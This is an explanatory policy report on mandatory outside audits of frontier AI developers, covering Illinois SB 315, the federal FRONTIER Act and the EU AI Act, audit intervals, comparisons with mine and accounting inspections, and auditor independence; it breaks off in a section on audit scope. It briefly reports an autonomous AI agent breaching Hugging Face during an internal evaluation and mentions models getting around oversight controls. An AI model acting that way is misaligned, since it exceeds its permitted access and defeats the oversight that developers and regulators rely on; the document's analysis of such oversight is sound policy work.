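# Scheduling inspections and handling insider complaints in mandatory audits of frontier AI developers

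## Which developers must be audited, by whom, and under which laws

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Several governments now regulate these companies because they fear the models could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping the developer's control. Much of this regulation relies on documents that the companies write about themselves, above all the frontier AI framework, a developer's published rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A mandatory audit adds an outside check on whether the company follows the law and its own framework.

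Illinois was the first US state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the yearly audit as the requirement that goes further than the laws of California and New York. The audits don't start until 2028, so most evidence on how well inspection works comes from older regimes in mining, health care, workplace safety, nuclear power and finance.

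### Who counts as a frontier developer

The US laws first define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand processors, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days of continuous running to reach that figure. The count includes any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies to an older model, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer, even if the model is not on sale.

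Only large frontier developers must be audited, and the laws define "large" differently. Illinois counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a small lab inside a big corporation qualifies. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered. Under the main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer is large if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

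If a company has raised billions, spends the money on training and sells little, Illinois law does not require an audit until its sales pass $500 million, however capable its model is. The federal bill would cover the company much sooner, but neither would cover a lab with no revenue.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

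### What there is to inspect

Section 10 of the Illinois law lists ten matters that a framework must cover, and most of them correspond to work that leaves records. The work begins with a training run, in which thousands of processors spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The developer then tests the model for dangerous capabilities, compares the results with its own thresholds, and adds safeguards where a result crosses one. Before release, someone has to review the results and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. An auditor can ask for the test results, the date of the review and the name of the person who signed it.

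The weights need guarding throughout, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Evidence that they are guarded includes access lists and security logs.

Internal use is the item an outsider would most easily overlook, since the public never sees it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal evaluation. The model was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a check limited to products on the market would have missed it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced two days after the disclosure, might have missed it too, because the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Illinois General Assembly put internal use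 on its list, including the risk that a model gets around the controls meant to oversee it.

### Testing, auditing and official inspection

Public debate often runs together three activities that need different people and different powers.

Testing examines a model by giving it tasks and measuring what it can do, such as whether it can find unknown flaws in software or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Testers need access to the model but can do most of the work without meeting anyone at the company, and their results apply to the version they tested. In the United States, federal testing before release is voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a June 2026 executive order that lets developers give agencies access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and that expressly rules out mandatory licensing. A bill that Representatives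 Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make the review mandatory and assign it to the National Security Agency.

An auditor examines a developer's conduct by comparing its records with its framework and checking whether it ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. The auditor can do this without querying the model. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state does not license auditors. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

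An Illinois audit is also limited because it measures compliance with Section 10, and the law leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer. A company can pass by writing a modest framework that covers the ten required matters and then following it. The federal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is meant to close this gap for very large developers. In addition to the yearly audit, they would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is much harder to judge than whether a company kept its commitments, and assessors could reasonably disagree.

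Public officers with a right of entry carry out official inspections. US mine inspectors, for example, can enter a mine without the operator's consent, whereas an auditor enters under a contract that the company signed. The Washington Examiner described the Illinois law as enabling "independent inspections of AI systems," which blurs the differences between official inspection, auditing and model testing. An auditor's visit is an inspection in the broad sense, since an outsider examines records, systems or staff, but no official takes part, and the law does not require the auditor to test a model.

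### The legal position in December 2026

| Law | Status and dates | Who is covered | Outside audit of the company | Right of entry for officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Over 10^26 operations; audit duty above $500 million annual revenue | Yes, yearly | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; framework duty above $500 million annual revenue | No | No |
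| New York RAISE Act | In force 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | No | No |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | General-purpose models; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations | No; the Code asks for outside evaluation of models | Not under the rules for general-purpose models |
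| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; audit duty from $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending over 36 months | Yes, yearly, plus an IVO for very large developers | No |

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three state laws nearly identical, and DLA Piper (2026) treats the audit as the one prominent exception. All three laws require published frameworks and incident reports. New York also sets up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Industry influence partly explains the similarity. A reporter who covers the subject said in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois bills before they passed. OpenAI's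 chief global affairs officer has used the term "reverse federalism" for the strategy of creating a national standard through matching state laws before Congress writes one.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the Illinois law takes effect. From that day, a large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, naming the company, its main owners and its contacts. The duties to report critical safety incidents and not to punish safety staff who speak up have no later start date. The framework duty starts on 1 January 2028. The audit duty starts the same day or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. Throughout 2027, the state can therefore receive incident reports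 and complaints about developers that the law does not yet require to be audited.

A company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the audit requirement starts to apply. The federal bill uses the same $1 million figure but counts each day as a separate violation, so a year without an audit could cost a developer up to $365 million.

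No other US state in the table requires an audit. Utah is the next candidate for a frontier safety law, as Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) summarizes the bill as covering safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees, and does not mention an auditor.

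The European Union instead lets the regulator examine models itself. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It may demand documents and information. If these do not settle whether a provider complies, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code and to the model through a programming interface or other technical means. It can require a provider to fix a problem, or to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Its safety chapter asks providers of the most capable models to have outside evaluators test those models, with some exceptions.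 Unlike Illinois, the European Union does not require a provider to hire someone to audit its conduct.

### Whether officials can enter

Neither the three state laws nor the federal bill as introduced gives officials a right to enter a frontier developer's premises. Illinois officials receive incident reports and a redacted copy of the audit report. Under the federal bill, the Commerce Department and the Attorney General could ask for an IVO's unredacted report and the material behind it. The department could also order an extra assessment, but the assessor, not officials, would carry it out. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no power to visit in any of the bill's nine sections. It does describe emergency orders, by which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

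The European Commission's powers over AI models cover documents and technical access but include no right to enter a developer's premises. However, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 also has the Commission's AI Office supervise AI systems, such as chatbots, when the same company made both the system and the underlying model. In that role the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, and EU product law allows such authorities to make unannounced visits. Those powers exist to check whether products comply with product rules, so it is doubtful that they could support a visit about a training run or the security of unreleased weights.

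The clearest American proposal for public inspectors is the National AI Charter Act, a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would require AI companies to hold renewable federal charters and to send high-risk systems to isolated government facilities for testing before release, and would let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns.

### Whether the federal bill can still pass

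H.R. 9925 will lapse unless it becomes law before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to start again. It almost certainly will not become law in time. The House sent it to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action when it was last updated in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor, was then hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. Instead the bill went back for rewriting. Trahan, its Democratic co-sponsor, published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text had still not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Both chambers would have to pass the unpublished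 bill, and the president would have to sign it, within a month.

The July bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in third-party auditing, risk transparency or incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the Illinois law as one of its targets. Under the November outline, federal law would set minimum requirements and leave more protective state laws in force. The outline would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* found that the July bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations, and it is less clear whether the outline fixes this.

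Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu is drafting his own testing and auditing bill. But a Republican president still has to sign whatever passes, and for that reason Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. Section 17 of the Illinois law already lets a developer comply by following a federal standard that the state has designated, if that standard requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

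## How often inspections must happen

Illinois currently has the only law that sets how often frontier developers must undergo outside audits. It requires one audit a year, starting in 2028. Whether that is often enough depends mostly on how long a safety lapse lasts and how likely an auditor is to notice it. Nobody has measured either for an AI company, so the best guides are simple arithmetic and the record of older inspection regimes, some of which have had a fixed minimum inspection frequency for decades.

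### The intervals in the AI laws

The Illinois General Assembly requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit it. That wording governs how often the company must hire an auditor, but it sets no deadline for finishing the work, no maximum gap between audits and no period that each audit must cover. If "annually" means once per calendar year, a company could have one audit in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, 23 months later. The state's Attorney General could argue for a stricter reading, but the question will not come up before 2029.

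The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the same yearly audit for large developers and a faster cycle for very large ones. A very large developer's IVO would decide how often to issue an assessment report, based on the "nature, severity, and evolution" of the risks, but would have to issue one at least every six months. The developer picks and pays the IVO, and one that reported monthly would probably cost more than one that reported twice a year, so six months will probably become the normal interval as well as the longest one, unless the Commerce Department writes stricter rules. An IVO that missed the deadline could lose its license, but the bill's daily fines for developers do not cover a late IVO report.

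The six-month cycle could also start late. A very large developer would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. If nobody qualified for a license, the cycle would never begin.

Both texts also call for a summary every three months of the developer's own assessments of the risk from using its models internally. The developer writes these summaries and can propose a different schedule, so they do not replace an outside inspection.

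### What a shorter interval buys

Suppose an inspector visits every T months, and a lapse begins at a random time and lasts L months. For example, nobody might read the alerts from a model's monitoring system during that period. If L is shorter than T, the chance that a visit falls within the lapse is L/T. An inspector who visits during the lapse notices it with probability p, so the overall chance of detection is pL/T. For a two-month lapse and p = 0.6, the chance of detection is 10 percent with yearly visits (0.6 × 2/12) and 20 percent with half-yearly visits.

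If each visit has the same independent chance p of catching a lapse, a lapse that never ends will eventually be caught, so what matters is the delay. With visits every T months, a lapse that starts at a random moment begins an average of T/2 months before the next visit. The inspector misses it an average of (1 − p)/p times before catching it, and each miss adds T months. The average delay is therefore T/2 + T(1 − p)/p. With p = 0.6, that is 6 + 8 = 14 months for yearly visits and 3 + 4 = 7 months for half-yearly ones.

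The value p = 0.6 is only an illustration, so the table shows results for lower and higher values. Each cell gives the chance of catching a two-month lapse, then the average delay in finding a permanent one.

| Interval | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5%; 34 months | 10%; 14 months | 15%; 7.3 months |
| 6 months | 10%; 17 months | 20%; 7 months | 30%; 3.7 months |
| 3 months | 20%; 8.5 months | 40%; 3.5 months | 60%; 1.8 months |

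Halving the interval doubles the chance of detection and halves the delay, whatever the value of p. But thoroughness matters about as much as frequency. An inspector who visits yearly and catches nine problems in ten finds a permanent lapse after about seven months, as does one who visits every six months and catches six in ten. If doubling the visits halves the attention given to each, and p drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of catching the short lapse stays at 10 percent and the delay in finding the permanent one rises from 14 months to 17. This could easily happen under a law that doubles the number of audits without adding auditors.

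The formula also assumes that auditors cannot detect a lapse after it ends. That is true of a blocked fire exit, which leaves no trace once it is cleared. But much of what goes wrong in a software company leaves a record, and an auditor can find the gap in the log months later. If the logs of a two-month lapse survive for another four months, L is in effect six months, and the yearly audit's chance of catching the lapse rises from 10 percent to 30 percent. If the logs survive for a year, the chance is at least 60 percent, with no extra visits. The Illinois law requires developers to keep their audit reports and any redacted material for at least five years, but it has no rule on keeping the underlying test results and security logs.

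The model's weakest assumption is that each visit is an independent chance of detection. An inspector who never looks in a certain place will miss what is there, however frequent the visits. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects the firms that audit listed companies, acknowledges in *Basics of Inspections* that an inspection does not cover all of a firm's audits and is not designed to find every deficiency in the ones it does cover.

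### What the fines add

If a developer stops following its own framework for two months and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, the Illinois cap of $1 million for a first violation limits its expected fine to $100,000, or less if the Attorney General might decide not to sue. For the smallest company that must be audited, $100,000 is 0.02 percent of a year's sales. Half-yearly audits would raise that share to 0.04 percent, so the interval between audits hardly matters to a company that thinks only about fines.

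Under the federal bill's daily fines, 60 days of the same lapse could cost up to $60 million. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $6 million. A very large developer would also be subject to the half-yearly IVO report. If the two schedules run independently, the combined chance of detection is 28 percent, and the expected fine is at most about $17 million.

The difference is larger for a permanent lapse. After 14 months the federal maximum would be about $425 million, while the Illinois maximum would still be $1 million, unless the Attorney General managed to count one lapse as several violations. A daily fine partly makes up for rare inspections because it keeps growing between them. The Illinois fine is flat, so almost all the pressure to fix a lapse early has to come from elsewhere, such as the published audit summary or the company's own staff.

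### Matching the interval to what changes

A board committee may stay the same for years while a software setting changes overnight, so a single inspection interval is unlikely to suit both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture, incident response and security in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as how a model behaves when customers call it over the internet, and raise an alert when something departs from the settings the auditors approved.

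Under this proposal, an audit finding also applies only to a particular model version, with particular safeguards, reaching users in a particular way. When one of those changes materially, the certificate gets a flag or a lower grade until someone reviews it. Brundage and colleagues argue that without such a rule, a correct finding could mislead readers within days or weeks. They admit that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count. Financial auditors can express materiality in dollars, but there is no such unit yet for a change in what a model can do.

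Automated monitoring brings T in the formula close to zero, but only for things that software can check. It can detect that a filter is off, but not that managers have stopped listening to the person who reads the alerts, so p for that problem stays near zero however often the software runs. Inspectors therefore still need to visit periodically, mostly to interview people and read minutes.

The companies' own auditors face the same choice. An internal audit team works for the company but reports to its board, and Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare four rhythms for one:

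- Yearly audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas. Moderate risks usually get a look every 12 to 24 months and low risks every 24 to 36.
- Quarterly or half-yearly audits keep findings fresher, but they are rare even in dangerous industries, because each formal audit takes several weeks.
- Rapid reviews take six to eight weeks and respond to something unexpected. They give limited assurance.
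- Continuous auditing relies on automated checks. It disturbs staff least, but it is expensive to build, it handles sensitive data, and somebody has to audit the auditing software.

Gomez and colleagues argue that yearly audits alone are too slow. They cite estimates that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every six months and that major models appear roughly every 110 days. At that pace, computing power rises fourfold and about three major models are released between one yearly audit and the next. They also argue against auditing much more often, because audits take up the safety team's time. If one audit takes six weeks of that time, a quarterly schedule takes 24 weeks, nearly half the year, and much of it comes out of the safety work that the audit is supposed to check. They borrow the term "assurance fatigue" for this problem. They would keep yearly audits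 for governance, where findings go out of date slowly, and use half-yearly or quarterly audits only for areas with a recent serious incident or a model that has crossed a danger threshold.

Both papers argue from analogy and professional practice, without data from any AI company. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organizations that assess AI developers and could gain from a rule that requires more assessments. Still, the papers agree on the main point, that a yearly visit suits the parts of a developer's safety work that change slowly. The Illinois law provides no outside check between audits on the parts that change quickly.

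*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes continuous examination instead of periodic visits as the basis of oversight. A federal team would continuously examine each developer's safety practices, much as Federal Reserve staff supervise the largest banks. Scheduled reviews would remain the main tool, but the blueprint sets no minimum frequency for them. It requires examiners to rotate, which guards against a team that always overlooks the same thing. ARI concedes that as the number of models grows, the government probably could not keep up continuous examination of every developer in every risk area and would need private assessors for part of the work. Without a minimum frequency, reviews could easily be cut back when staff run short.

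### Fixed minimums in other sectors

U.S. law sets a minimum inspection frequency for mines, nursing homes and the accounting firms that audit listed companies. The minimum for mines is in the U.S. Code's *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*, the one for accounting firms is in a separate part of the Code, and the one for nursing homes is in a federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces. Until 2012, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to inspect each registered drug plant every two years, and the same rule covered makers of higher-risk medical devices until 2017. In both cases, Congress replaced the two-year rule with a schedule that the agency sets according to risk.

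| Regime | Minimum | Who answers for a missed inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Underground mines | 4 full inspections a year | The federal mine agency |
| Surface mines | 2 full inspections a year | The federal mine agency |
| Nursing homes | Within 15 months of the last survey; statewide average of 12 months or less | The state survey agency, to the federal government |
| Firms auditing more than 100 listed companies | Yearly | The PCAOB |
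| Firms auditing 100 or fewer | Every 3 years | The PCAOB |
| Drug and device plants | None since 2012 (drugs) and 2017 (devices); risk-based schedule | The FDA, with no fixed date to miss |
| Illinois frontier developers | Yearly from 2028 | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Yearly audit; IVO report every 6 months | The developer for the audit; the IVO for its report |

The mining rule is the strictest and most detailed. Each of the four required inspections must cover the mine "in its entirety", and more dangerous mines get extra visits. A mine that gives off more than one million cubic feet of methane or other explosive gas in 24 hours gets at least one spot inspection every five working days, on top of the regular ones. Above 500,000 cubic feet the interval is ten working days, and above 200,000 it is fifteen. These intervals mean roughly 52, 26 and 17 extra visits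 a year. A mine also goes on the five-day schedule if a gas explosion there killed or seriously injured someone in the past five years. Inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) also respond to complaints of hazardous conditions, according to the agency's page *Mine Inspections*.

The AI laws have no equivalent of the methane scale. The federal bill's tiers depend on a company's revenue and spending, which are easy to verify but are a poor guide to how dangerous its latest model is. A closer match would tie the interval to test results, so that inspectors visited a developer more often if its model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. But a mine inspector can measure the gas, whereas an AI developer runs most of the tests on its own models and sets the thresholds itself. If a high score meant monthly inspections, the developer would have a reason to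 test less thoroughly.

Nursing home rules add flexibility differently, by limiting the gap between inspections to 15 months for each home and an average of 12 months across the state. A state can visit a good home after 14 months and a bad one after nine, but it cannot let inspections slow down overall. The Illinois audit law has neither limit. Requiring each audit to finish within 15 months of the last would rule out the 23-month gap.

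Under the accounting rule, how often a firm is inspected depends on its size. The PCAOB can change the schedule by rule if it finds that a different one serves investors, and it can order special inspections. In practice, only six firms must be inspected every year.

### When agencies miss the minimum

A legal minimum does not guarantee that inspections happen on time. Nursing home surveys fell far behind after the pandemic. McKnight's, a trade publication, reported that the average home's latest standard survey was about 500 days old, up from about 270 before the pandemic and past the 15-month limit (about 456 days). The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which pays states to do the surveys, threatened to take back money or send in outside contractors, but McKnight's doubted that CMS had the staff to follow through.

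A legal deadline does not provide the inspectors needed to meet it, but this one did let outsiders see the problem, because a trade publication could compare the actual interval of 500 days with the limit of 15 months. The FDA has no such deadline for drug and device plants, so a slowdown there is harder to call a failure.

The AI laws put the duty on the company instead. In Illinois, a developer that goes without an audit has broken the law, even if the state's budget has been cut. This removes budget cuts as a cause of missed inspections, but a shortage of auditors could still cause them, because every developer will be hiring from the same small pool of people who understand both auditing and frontier models. Under the federal bill, the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether there were enough licensed IVOs to meet demand.

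A regulator can also meet the minimum inspection frequency and still get less from its inspections. The PCAOB inspected the six largest firms for 2025, as the law requires. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies, meaning that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, fell from 26 percent in the 2023 inspections to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 percent to 28 percent and then 5 percent. The post estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the latest overall drop, and says the existing trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent.

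The post suggests that the Board or the Securities and Exchange Commission, both under new leadership, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed, though this is speculation about a confidential process, as the post notes. The firms may instead have improved, or the Board may have picked easier audits to inspect. Budget cuts are a weaker explanation than they look, because PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* describes a 9.4 percent cut and 47 fewer staff by the end of 2026, the year after the inspections in question. The interval between inspections stayed at one year throughout, so an outsider cannot use it to tell which explanation is right.

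### Whether a visit changes anything

The argument so far assumes that finding a lapse is worth the effort. The best evidence that inspections make workplaces safer comes from *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012). California's workplace safety agency had picked some employers in high-hazard industries at random for inspection, and the paper compared the inspected workplaces with similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have differed only in whether an inspector came.

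Inspected workplaces later had fewer injuries than the comparison group. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, got worse credit ratings or went out of business more often.

Later work on federal inspections mostly supports this. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a national program that assigned some inspections at random, and found that inspected workplaces had fewer serious injuries for several years. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on the inspection list. It found that inspections reduced cases that kept people off work or on restricted duties in the following year, but found no effect on other cases or in later years.

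That disagreement matters for the choice of interval. If one visit improves safety for several years, a second visit six months later may add little. If the effect is gone after a year, maintaining it would take at least about one visit a year. None of these studies settles the question, because they all compare a visit with no visit rather than a yearly schedule with a half-yearly one.

They also carry over to AI only in part. Workplace injuries are common enough to count, and California had many workplaces to compare. The Illinois audit duty will reach only a few companies, and the catastrophes it aims to prevent have not happened. The inspectors in these studies were also officials who could cite an employer for violations, whereas the Illinois auditor can only write a report. A similar study of AI audits, which nobody has started, would have to measure something more common, such as the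 share of promised safety tests that a developer ran on time, and compare it before and after an audit.

### For and against a fixed minimum

The strongest reason to set the frequency of inspections in law is that an agency or company cannot then quietly stop doing them. Inspections cost money every year, and their benefit is accidents that do not happen, so they are easy to cut. An administration that dislikes a regulator can shrink its inspection program without announcing a change in policy. If the law sets the frequency, the administration has to ask the legislature to change it or miss the target in public.

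Critics reply that a quota turns inspections into a formality. Inspectors who must visit every underground mine four times will visit the safe ones as often as the dangerous ones, and an agency judged by its number of visits will focus on that number. The accounting results are at least consistent with that worry. Congress accepted a version of this argument when it freed the FDA from its two-year rule, which had sent inspectors to low-risk plants as often as to high-risk ones.

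The mining law partly solves this problem by fixing what inspections must cover as well as how many there must be. Illinois already comes close to this, because its audit must measure compliance with all of Section 10. The nursing home rule addresses the complaint about waste by combining a maximum interval for each home with a statewide average. The FDA's solution is to leave the whole schedule to the agency's judgment. That works as long as the agency has the staff and the will to inspect, but a required minimum is meant to protect against the lack of either.

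Waste is a smaller objection for frontier AI than for mining, because there are thousands of mines and only a few large developers. A yearly audit of each developer would use few auditors even if half the audits found nothing. The burden on developers' safety staff is more serious, and it grows with every extra audit. This suggests keeping the full audit yearly, with a firm limit on the time between audits, and putting any extra effort into making each audit more thorough and requiring developers to keep their logs for at least a year. By the arithmetic above, a one-year rule on logs raises a yearly audit's chance of catching a two-month lapse from 10 percent to at least 60 percent, while switching to half-yearly audits instead raises it to 20 percent.

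## Carrying out a routine audit, from hiring the auditor to publishing the report

No company has yet had a legally required audit of its frontier AI work, so evidence on how the rules might work comes from voluntary reviews, experiments on AI models and factory audits. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, the stalled federal bill, copies much of the Illinois wording, while the IVO's assessment differs from it at nearly every step.

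| Step | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do it | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Same | A firm with a Commerce Department license |
| Main question | Does the developer comply with Section 10? | Does it follow its own framework? | Are its safeguards adequate? |
| Access | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Materials, records, staff and systems, in good time | Same, on request |
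| Limits the developer may set | Review on its premises, no notes or copies, confidentiality | Same | Only reasonable, "narrowly tailored" ones |
| Developer's reply | None required | None required | Within 14 days; report to government by day 30 |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Officials entitled to the full report | None | Commerce Department | Commerce Department; Attorney General on request |

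### Choosing and paying the auditor

Illinois developers pick their own auditor, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Financial auditors have such standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria for frontier AI detailed enough to use. Until such criteria exist, two competent auditors could test the same company differently and reach different conclusions, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

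The law bans financial interests and results-based fees, but it has no other express rule on an auditor that also sells the developer consulting, earns most of its income from that developer, or employs people who worked there a month earlier. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure doesn't remove them. Brundage and colleagues would separate auditing from consulting, require cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and forbid lead auditors to hold shares in the company they audit.

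Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on one client. Under rules in other sectors, a client commonly counts as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's yearly fees. To stay below those thresholds, an auditor with a $1 million contract would need total fees of about $7 million to $10 million a year. That is a lot for this market. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit might have to be higher for frontier AI because there are so few clients.

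Developers' worries about secrets make this harder. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, one measure under discussion in October 2026 would stop evaluators who work inside one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but also tie each evaluator's income to a single company.

Even an auditor with no shares and a fixed fee may want next year's contract. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. Some plants went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. For a random group of 233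 plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent a second team to measure pollution again at a random sample of plants.
- In the second year, they paid auditors partly for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

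Illinois's law creates the same conflict of interest that existed in Gujarat, so the finding on false reports is a serious warning. Gujarat's reforms carry over less well. A Gujarat auditor reported a number that a second team could check with the same instruments. A frontier auditor often reports a judgment, such as whether the head of safety has enough authority, and an honest second auditor might disagree. Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many clients, and Illinois will have few of either. Gujarat introduced its four reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot clearly show which of them produced the results. The drop in pollution may also be harder to reproduce, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that broke the rules, while Illinois can only sue for a capped fine.

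The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives includes something like the second measurement, whereas in Illinois nobody checks the auditor's work. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could use its extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. The department would also have to revoke an IVO's license if models that the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This requirement would give an IVO a reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many. The developer would still choose and pay the IVO.

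Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that don't leave auditors dependent on the companies they audit. How to pay auditors was still unsettled in October. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA had signed a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators' relationships with these companies as lopsided because no uniform rules govern those relationships.

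### Agreeing the scope

The Illinois auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section," meaning Section 10. Lawyers have described this more broadly. Levi and colleagues write that a third party must audit developers' "compliance annually," which a reader could take to mean compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper calls the duty "third-party audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models," though the auditor doesn't have to test a model. Latham & Watkins call it an "annual compliance audit," which is accurate but doesn't specify what the company must comply with.

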